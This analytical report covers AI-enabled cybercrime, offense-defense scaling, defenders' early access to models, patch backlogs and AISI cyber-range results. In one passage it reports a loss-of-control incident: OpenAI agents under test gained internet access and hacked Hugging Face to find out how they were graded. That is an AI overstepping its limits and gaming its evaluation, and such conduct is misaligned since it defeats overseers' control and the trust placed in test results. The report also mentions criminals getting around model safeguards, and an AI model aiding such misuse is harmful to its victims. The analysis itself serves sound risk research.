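K sets the overall number of targets. The exponent a describes how quickly targets become rarer as their value rises. Under the break-even condition, a target is worth attacking if its value v exceeds c, the cost of one success. The number of profitable targets is therefore K × c⁻ᵃ, so halving c multiplies it by 2ᵃ.

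| Exponent a | Number of profitable targets when the cost halves | Their combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | hardly changes |
| 1 | × 2 | grows by the same amount each time |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

The combined value of the targets worth attacking grows more slowly than their number because the newly profitable ones are always the least valuable. If damage is proportional to what attackers gain, it too grows more slowly than the number of attacks. Economists often find that company sizes roughly follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. With that exponent, each halving of the cost of an attack would double the number of companies worth attacking but add only a fixed amount to their combined value.

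Under a power law, targets don't cluster around any particular value, so growth in the number of profitable targets never suddenly accelerates while costs fall at a constant rate. If costs fell by 22% every two months, as in the earlier example, they would halve in just under six months. With a = 1, the number of profitable targets would grow by 28% every two months. That is fast, but anyone counting attacks would see the trend from the beginning, whereas in the earlier example of nearly identical firms there were no attacks to count for almost ten months.

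Real targets may not be spread so evenly in difficulty. If a few firms are easy to attack and most of the others are about equally hard, damage would level off once attackers had reached the easy firms, then climb again when models became good enough to attack the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar effect in test scores, where combining easy and hard groups of questions can create an apparent threshold.

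The averaging fails if the targets share a weakness. React2Shell exposed tens of thousands of servers to the same exploit, regardless of how much their owners were worth. If AI draws attackers towards little-used programs, as Carlini and colleagues expect, more of the damage will come from many small, separate discoveries, which will strengthen the averaging argument.

Averaging also doesn't smooth out a sudden fall in the cost of attacks. If a new open-weight model made successful attacks ten times cheaper overnight, the number of profitable targets would rise tenfold with a = 1. If a is well below 1, most of the value lies in a few very large targets. Total damage would then depend on whether attackers broke into those few, and adding up thousands of small victims would do little to smooth it.

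### What hacking skill doesn't supply

A criminal who can break into any network still has to find people to work with, move the money, avoid arrest and choose victims who will pay. Suppose, for illustration, that hacking makes up 30% of the cost of a successful extortion. A model that did the hacking for free would cut the total cost by 30%, and with a = 1 the number of profitable targets would rise by 43%. Further progress in hacking would add no more targets. The calculation doesn't cover people who currently can't hack however much they spend.

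In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) give AI-written phishing as one of two examples of feared AI abilities that did little harm. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sharp drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited the fraudsters. Fraudsters may not even want convincing emails. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their messages obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

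The other example is adversarial images, pictures with small, calculated changes that make an AI system misidentify them. The 2013 paper that started this line of research has over 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simple, such as wearing a mask. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that tests of hacking skill identify a danger and give some indication of how often an attack would work, but don't measure how many attackers would adopt the method or how much damage it would do.

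The Freenom case also gives some support to the fear that harm could jump suddenly. Phishing hardly changed when the writing improved, but it fell abruptly when fraudsters lost their free web addresses. If AI removed whatever currently limits a crime, that crime could rise just as abruptly.

Malcolm Murray had expected more cybercrime by 2025, and the security experts in a forecasting study he ran had predicted large increases. In an essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily, he asked why attacks and losses were growing without an exponential surge. He thought slow adoption was an unlikely reason, since criminals spend so much time online. He gave more weight to two other explanations, that existing methods were already profitable and that AI helped with only the early steps of an attack. The second explanation is now weaker because the best models can complete some simulated attacks from beginning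 to end.

The fullest evidence on criminals' own experience comes from Hughes and colleagues, who drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They argue that a lack of coding skill did not hold most of these criminals back. Novices already had ready-made scripts and gained little from AI, while skilled users saved some time on routine programming. The "boring" work of administration, dealing with customers and getting money out was harder than the coding. The researchers found no market for AI services that would manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out the proceeds.

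Safeguards and competition also slowed growth. Forum users complained that their ways around a model's safeguards rarely lasted more than a week. Romance scammers said they were losing victims to chatbots and that people had become more suspicious of automated messages. When more attackers pursue the same victims, each attempt earns less. From January 2026, many forum members adopted Claude for ordinary programming, at about the same time as legitimate companies. Some then announced finished projects and complained that they couldn't make money from them.

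Hughes and colleagues conclude that, up to mid-2026, AI had not caused a major disruption on the hacking side of this economy. They studied forums that anyone can join, so closed gangs and intelligence services may have got much further. But they argue that a breakthrough would probably have led people to sell tools and services on the open forums too.

These findings support Lukošiūtė and Swanda's general argument, but some of its details are out of date. Hughes and colleagues list approach emails and social fraud among the areas where AI has changed criminals' work most, so the low figures for 2023 may partly have reflected slow adoption, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda allowed. They also rated chatbot assistance as a moderate risk, partly because it gave attackers few practical advantages. Criminals' AI agents have since found a zero-day by themselves, which is a much larger advantage.

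The other limits could also weaken. Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme scenario, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", in which agents also take over the organising and much of the administration. In the extortion example, the remaining 70% of the cost would start to fall too, and the ceiling on growth would rise. They regard this scenario as hypothetical, and in 2026 they saw agents mainly doing routine maintenance and running fake accounts.

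### How fast people and organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument about the pace of change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. The word doesn't mean mundane or predictable, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones.

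The rapid progress of models since 2025 doesn't contradict this argument, which is about what happens after a model exists. The forum evidence fits it fairly well, since criminals took up coding assistants at about the same pace as everyone else and then had trouble making money from them. But there are two difficulties in applying the argument to cybercrime. Models improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, and breaking into a computer is one of them. Also, many of the limits, such as the need to launder the proceeds, apply only to people who want money and not to saboteurs.

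An AI agent acting on its own may not need money or accomplices either. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

A steady rise in harm can also be sudden, in the sense defined earlier, when institutions adapt slowly. Hospitals, councils and small firms need time to replace old systems and train staff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and want organisations to reform as well as rely on safer models. How gradually harm rises will therefore depend partly on how quickly defenders use the same models.

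## Why defenders could gain first

A jump in a model's ability to find flaws could make computers safer, because the people who write the software can use the model too. In the formula H = N × P × h, every flaw they repair lowers P, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attackers made three times as many attempts, but each was a quarter as likely to succeed and h stayed the same, yearly harm would fall by 25%.

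Software makers have two advantages over attackers. They can change the code, so a single repair can protect every user, and AI companies can give them a new model months before anyone else gets it. How much these advantages help depends on how many flaws the software contains and how quickly repairs reach the machines that run it.

### What happens when both sides search harder

The offense-defense balance describes how much an advance helps attackers compared with defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides increase their efforts together. The question is relevant to AI because giving both sides a better search tool has much the same effect as giving each a larger team of searchers.

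Their model of hacking starts with a program that contains N vulnerabilities. In a given period, the attacker searches hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D. Each side finds a random selection, whatever the other finds. The attacker gets a zero-day only from a flaw that the defender has missed, and the defender misses a share (N − D)/N of all flaws. The attacker can therefore expect

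S = A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, where neither A nor D can exceed N. If both sides make the same effort, A and D are the same number x, and the formula becomes S = x − x²/N. The table applies it to a program with 100 flaws and to one with 10,000.

| Flaws that each side finds | Attacker's zero-days if the program has 100 flaws | Attacker's zero-days if it has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
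| 25 | 19 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 74 |
| 90 | 9 | 89 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 |

In the program with 100 flaws, more searching helps the attacker at first. When each side finds ten, the defender has on average found only one of the attacker's ten, so the attacker can still use the other nine. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds, and if the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate on gaps in the border until the defending army is large enough to cover all of it.

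Extra effort by the defender also lowers the peak number of zero-days. If the defender of the smaller program always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker never has more than about 12 zero-days, and has none once the defender has found all 100.

In every row for the program with 10,000 flaws, the attacker keeps nearly all the flaws it finds. Each side would have to find 5,000 before further searching by both favoured the defender. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so repairs hardly reduce the attackers' stock of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but expect it to stop being true if defenders learn to find most of them.

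Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws more often than they would by chance, especially if they use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that such overlap favours the defender. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and a model can find 100 of them, always the same 100. If the software's maker uses the model first and repairs all 100, an attacker with the same model will find nothing, although 9,900 flaws remain. If the maker repairs only 12, the attacker can still find the other 88. With complete overlap, defenders need to repair only the flaws that the attackers' next tools will find, but they need to finish before the attackers have those tools.

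The basic model leaves out new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find flaws faster than developers add them, and AI affects both rates. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites research by the security company Veracode in which AI introduced a security risk in roughly 44% of code-writing tasks. AI-written patches can add flaws in the same way.

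Some kinds of defence may never reach the point where no attack can succeed. When a warship fires missiles at incoming missiles, each shot has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire more, more incoming missiles get through. Watching a network for intruders is probably more like missile defence than like repairing code. If the monitoring misses a fixed share of attacks, doubling the number of attacks doubles the number of break-ins.

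### Early access for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a lead. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software used Mythos Preview on their own code, and Anthropic used it to scan open-source projects. The company did not release the model publicly because it believed no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

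OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a similar programme, in which only verified defenders may use a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. The model solved 39.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, compared with about 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

By October, Anthropic's restrictions depended on the user's permissions as well as the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most hacking work, but vetted security professionals can apply for weaker restrictions at three levels. The Hacker News reports a test of these controls with Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 tasks of CyScenarioBench. The safeguards stopped ordinary users at the first prompt of every task and blocked 46 tasks at the level for defensive work. They blocked none at the level for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number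 as without safeguards.

Defenders keep this lead only while attackers can't bypass the safeguards and have no equally capable open-weight model. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months, the range AISI cited in late 2025, they would match April's Mythos Preview between August and December 2026.

The defenders' lead may always have been smaller than it looked. Schneier denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with publicly available models. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse at exploiting flaws.

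### Flaws found, flaws fixed and fixes installed

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. The largest published figures count only the flaws found. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News, and Anthropic expects the true number to be much higher because only some partners answered its survey. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public records don't include what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Outsiders can therefore measure only the fixes to open-source software.

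Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts flaws at each stage, from when a model first flags a possible flaw to when a patch is released. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), giving figures for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Software | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Fixes installed | Source |
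|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Automatic by default | Anthropic |
| Linux kernel, October 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Varies with the maker and owner of each device | Martin |
| Open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 suspected, 5,087 reported to the projects | 629 | Not counted | Anthropic |

Firefox is the best case for defenders. Mozilla, which makes the browser, found and fixed the 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, and most users probably received the repairs soon after release. Two Firefox versions earlier, Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many with an older Claude model. The much larger number found later means that Firefox had not been close to running out of flaws, and that the older model had left many for an attacker to find. The 271 repairs may have brought Firefox closer to running out, but only later searches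 can show whether they did.

The kernel figure is harder to interpret. Horne credits AI with speeding up both discovery and repair, but his total doesn't separate the flaws that AI found from the rest. Linux runs on phones, routers and factory equipment as well as servers, and the maker of each product has to adopt a kernel fix before its owner can install it.

In Anthropic's open-source results, repair is falling behind discovery. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and the projects had patched 97. Although the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12% by 2 November, the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. New reports had arrived between six and seven times as fast as patches. In the earlier queue model, this load is far above what the team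 can handle.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, at some projects' request, and says they may include false alarms. Other reports in the backlog are recent. But several maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used projects, cited by OpenAI, found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

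Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck makes the harshest criticism. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws since then. The count probably understates the repairs, since the ledger has entries for less than a fifth of the suspected flaws. Anthropic's dashboard total rose from 421 to 629 patches over the same two months.

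His doubts about quality are better founded. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of them. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, later rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

Garrity also noticed that entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. He had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so bookkeeping may explain some of the sudden rise. But if the duplicates come from separate searches, they suggest the overlap that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. They would also mean that attackers with similar tools would find many of the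 flaws now waiting for a patch.

Vulnerabilities get fixed faster when the code's owner fixes them. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for companies, users of the tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source projects had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers. OpenAI reported in June that users of its own scanner had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that an automatic check had classed over 500,000 as fixed. Those totals come from OpenAI's own tool, and a finding may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw.

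Some companies now fix flaws in the open-source projects they depend on. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort by Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM. OpenAI pays security experts to check reports and prepare patches before maintainers see them, and their first five-day sprint produced dozens of accepted patches. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it will also shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

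Software makers across the industry are releasing record numbers of patches. One release from Palo Alto Networks in spring 2026 contained over five times the usual number, and Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. These numbers are good evidence that makers are fixing more flaws, but they also mean that everyone who runs the software has more patches to test and install. Even hackers linked to governments often get in because the victim hadn't installed a patch in time, according to the NCSC.

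By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic. We would expect a low number if defenders were ahead of attackers, but attackers use few known flaws anyway.

### What a patch gives away

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines the maker changed and work out what was wrong with them. Makers usually hold back the technical details for some weeks after a patch, but they can't hide the patch itself, and in an open-source project anyone can read the change. Models that are good at turning known flaws into exploits make this work faster and cheaper.

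If attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, the patch does more good than harm only once enough systems have installed it. Let q be the probability that attackers knew about the flaw before the patch was released, and u the share of systems that haven't installed the patch. The expected share of systems that attackers can reach through the flaw is q before the release and u afterwards. The patch has therefore reduced the danger once u is smaller than q. That requires more than 90% of systems to have updated if q is 10%, but only just over 20% if q is 80%.

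During early access, defenders repair flaws that attackers probably would not have found yet. Each patch points to the flaw it repairs, so this is when patches reveal the most to attackers. Leaving the flaws unrepaired would still be worse in the long run, because attackers become more likely to find them as their models improve, and an unrepaired flaw stays open for as long as the software is in use. But early access helps users only if they install patches quickly, and many organisations take weeks or months.

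### Why attackers may be freer to use AI

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He reasoned that attackers get a clear signal of success, which suits automated tools, and lose little when an attempt fails. Defensive work often has no clear point of success, and defenders act on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote staff and a wrong firewall rule can stop part of a business from running.

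A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for the result. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and an outage caused by their own defenders. He concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports, and accepts that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to use.

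This argument is strongest for the people who run networks. A developer looking for flaws in source code gets a clear signal, such as an input that crashes the program, and can test a repair on a copy before releasing it. But the customer who has to install that repair on a working hospital system faces the problem Chismon describes. His account fits the figures above, in which AI has sped up discovery most and repair less. It also suggests that installation will improve more slowly than either.

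Two months later, the NCSC was more hopeful in its annual report. It expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who can monitor and change their own systems and decide what counts as normal behaviour on them, but warns that they will have to invest to realise it. At the report's launch, Horne warned that there could be an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. The two statements are compatible if attackers gain in the short run and defenders later, as in the offensive-then-defensive pattern.

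### Which systems would benefit

Defenders are likely to gain first where they get a strong model before attackers do and can repair most of the flaws it finds while their lead lasts. The software's owner must control the code and have people to fix it, and the repairs must reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws that the patches reveal. Firefox comes close to meeting all these conditions. Many cloud services do too, because the provider can update its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything.

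Old devices that no longer get support cannot meet the last condition. Horne criticised organisations that keep running such systems, often to save money. If an old router shares code with a newer model, a patch for the newer one can reveal a flaw in the old one that the maker will not fix. In the calculation above, u stays at 100% for the old router, so the patch can only make its owner less safe.

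Unmaintained software has no defender, so D is zero and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives S = A. Attackers keep every flaw they find, and better tools help only them. The little-used browser extensions that Carlini and colleagues searched are close to this case, since almost no developer replied. Over the same few months, harm could therefore fall for people who use well-supported software and rise sharply for those who depend on neglected programs.

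Small organisations benefit from repairs to the products they use, but someone there still has to install the repairs, and a firm without security staff is unlikely to apply for access to a restricted model. AI companies are trying to reach such firms indirectly. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that more security companies could build OpenAI's strongest hacking models into the products and services they sell. This extends protection to their customers, but not to firms that buy no security service.

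## Whether AI hacking ability has risen smoothly

The puzzle about sudden harm assumes that the models' hacking ability has itself grown steadily. AISI's results are useful for checking this because it has given many successive models the same tests. The results show fairly regular but accelerating growth until early 2026. From April 2026 the best models performed well above the earlier trend, and by December they had beaten the hardest test AISI had built. It is hard to tell whether ability jumped suddenly or grew quickly but continuously, because tests have tended to stop being informative soon after models began to pass them.

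### Time horizons and where the scale ends

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason before they answer appeared. The change raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

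The February estimate looks fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate data on software tasks give a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 is less certain, because the older estimate was based on even fewer models.

In November the doubling time was eight months at both the 80% and the 50% success level, so the choice of level didn't affect how fast horizons grew. The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt has a larger effect. AISI keeps the limit low to compare old and new models on equal terms, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do. The limit also means that the horizon partly measures token efficiency. A model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens gets a longer horizon, even if its predecessor could have solved the same tasks with more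 tokens. Greater efficiency may explain some of the April rise.

Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. It did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit, so the limit had held it back there rather than a lack of skill.

The two April models had therefore reached the measure's ceiling. A horizon of 15 hours fits such results about as well as one of 150, and AISI's upper error bars for both models are very wide. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. There is good evidence that the April models beat the trend, but the size of the gap is unknown.

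Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Mythos Preview gives a rough lower limit on the jump. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would require about five doublings, or 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview solved every task of that length within about seven months. The comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest hacking model at the time. However, Sonnet 4.5 would have had to trail the leading models by about 16 months to explain the whole difference.

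Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. AISI sorts its puzzles by the skill they require, and models still fail some attempts at the hardest, expert-level puzzles. No model could complete one before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of that model succeeded at 73% of attempts at these puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens.

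### The effect of the token budget

The rise looks more or less steep depending on how much computing the testers allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular in which both let models from November 2025 and earlier use far more computing than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that compressed the record of earlier work.

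Older models tended to lose track of what they were doing, so longer attempts mostly added expense, but newer models kept making progress. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In that example, the budget doubles between four and five times, and each doubling adds a little over five points.

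A fixed, low token budget therefore understates progress, and does so more with each generation because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If two laboratories tested the same models with different limits, one could correctly report a gentle rise in capability and the other a steep one. Attackers don't have to keep to these limits. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

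Extra tokens are wasted past a certain point, so Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success. On difficult tasks, this cost falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Testers who find the lowest point know roughly what budget a sensible attacker would choose. The pattern may be peculiar to hacking, since METR's results suggest that large budgets don't help as much with every kind of software work.

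### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges help show whether ability has risen smoothly, because each run produces both a graded score (how many steps the model completed) and an all-or-nothing one (whether it finished). The Last Ones is a range with about 20 machines on four connected networks. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, and the model starts with a foothold inside the range. The table combines AISI's reports with figures that Anterola and colleagues collected.

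| Model | Release | Average steps (of 32) | Runs completed | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 100 million in 5 runs, 10 million in the rest |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 100 million in 5 runs, 10 million in the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 100 million |
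| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 100 million |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 (early version) | 3 of 10 (early version), 6 of 10 (later version) | 100 million |

The average number of steps rose throughout, and faster as time went on. It grew by about nine in the 15 months to Opus 4.5, by five in the next three months and by six in the two months after that. GPT-4o's smaller budget lowered its score, so the early growth was probably slower than it looks. The average never jumped suddenly from zero, but completions in the same runs stayed at zero for 20 months and then appeared in two models within one month. Anyone tracking only completions would have seen the ability appear suddenly.

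The unequal token budgets also make the zeros weaker evidence. Only five of Opus 4.5's runs had the full 100 million tokens, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. On this range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Published figures for the two April models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, disagree because some of them mix results from two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI reported that an early version averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs. A later version finished six. Anterola and colleagues list the early version's average with the later version's completions, so Mythos Preview appears to match GPT-5.5's average of about 22 steps but finish six runs to its two. The arithmetic also supports pairing the 22-step average with three completions.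 If six of the ten runs had reached step 32, the other four would have averaged only seven steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 managed. With three completions, the failed runs average nearly 18 steps, which is much more plausible.

For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues took the figure of two from OpenAI's own report on the model, while AISI counts three. A difference of one run in ten means little. Even the difference between two and six could be luck. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time (p ≈ 0.17). The same test gives p ≈ 0.21 when comparing Opus 4.6's zero completions with the early Mythos Preview's three, and p ≈ 0.01 when comparing them with the later version's six. The celebrated first completion was therefore weak evidence of progress on its own, and the evidence became strong only with the second round.

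A second range supports the view that the later version really was better. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The early Mythos Preview never finished it, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network rather than the industrial part. The later version finished three of ten runs, the first model to do so. AISI commented that ability can jump noticeably between two versions of one model without a new release. Public release dates therefore show only roughly when abilities appeared.

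By July 2026, The Last Ones was also becoming less useful as a test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the leading American models now averaged 28.5 steps and that the two best results were six and seven completions out of ten. Sperisen and colleagues had warned that undefended ranges might soon become saturated, and thought the hacking puzzles were already close to that point.

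### Zero Energy

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges with advice from Britain's NCSC. The designers of The Last Ones included a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no such route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that it follows many of the practices defenders recommend.

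| Model | Runs completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

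The test was easier than a real attack, partly because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, used a version from before the public release. The safeguards limit what customers can do. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The more capable model was therefore also harder to misuse through OpenAI's service, at least by the methods OpenAI tried.

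Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network. A model that spends 15 hours experimenting on a company's machines would give an alert team many chances to notice it. An error in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a foothold that AISI had not intended. In their own tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress in the target system, so the error casts some doubt on the times and costs. It casts less doubt on the overall result, because a foothold is only the beginning of an attack and every model starts The Last Ones with one by design.

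### A jump, or a gap between tested models?

The NCSC's response to the result is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). There are three reasons to doubt that ability itself rose as abruptly as the completion rate, which went from zero to 100%.

AISI has so far reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models, and expects to test other developers' models later. Three data points from one company are too few to show the shape of the trend. A model from another developer might well finish a third or half of its runs, which would make the sudden jump look gradual.

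Completion counts also don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got. It could have failed near the end every time. On The Last Ones, a model that completed half the steps on average and one that completed fewer than two looked equally harmless when judged only by completions.

Irregular has tested the same pair of models on tasks with graded difficulty, and found a large improvement but not a leap from nothing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

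| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (whole scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws to guide them. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most difficulty levels and more than quadrupled it on the easiest. That is a big gain for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of this work, and neither model could complete the elite tasks.

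The multiplication of steps in an attack chain only partly explains how an improvement of this size could turn certain failure into certain success on a range. To raise its chance of finishing a 32-step attack from 10% to 90%, a model that gets one try per step must cut its failure rate at each step from about 7% to 0.3%. That is roughly a 20-fold improvement, far more than Irregular measured. With one retry per step, however, the failure rate per try only has to fall from about 26% to 6%, and more retries reduce the required gain further. GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days and could repair its own tools, so it had ample opportunity to try again. A strong but not extraordinary improvement could therefore have been enough, provided that the model tried different approaches when it retried instead of repeating the same mistake.

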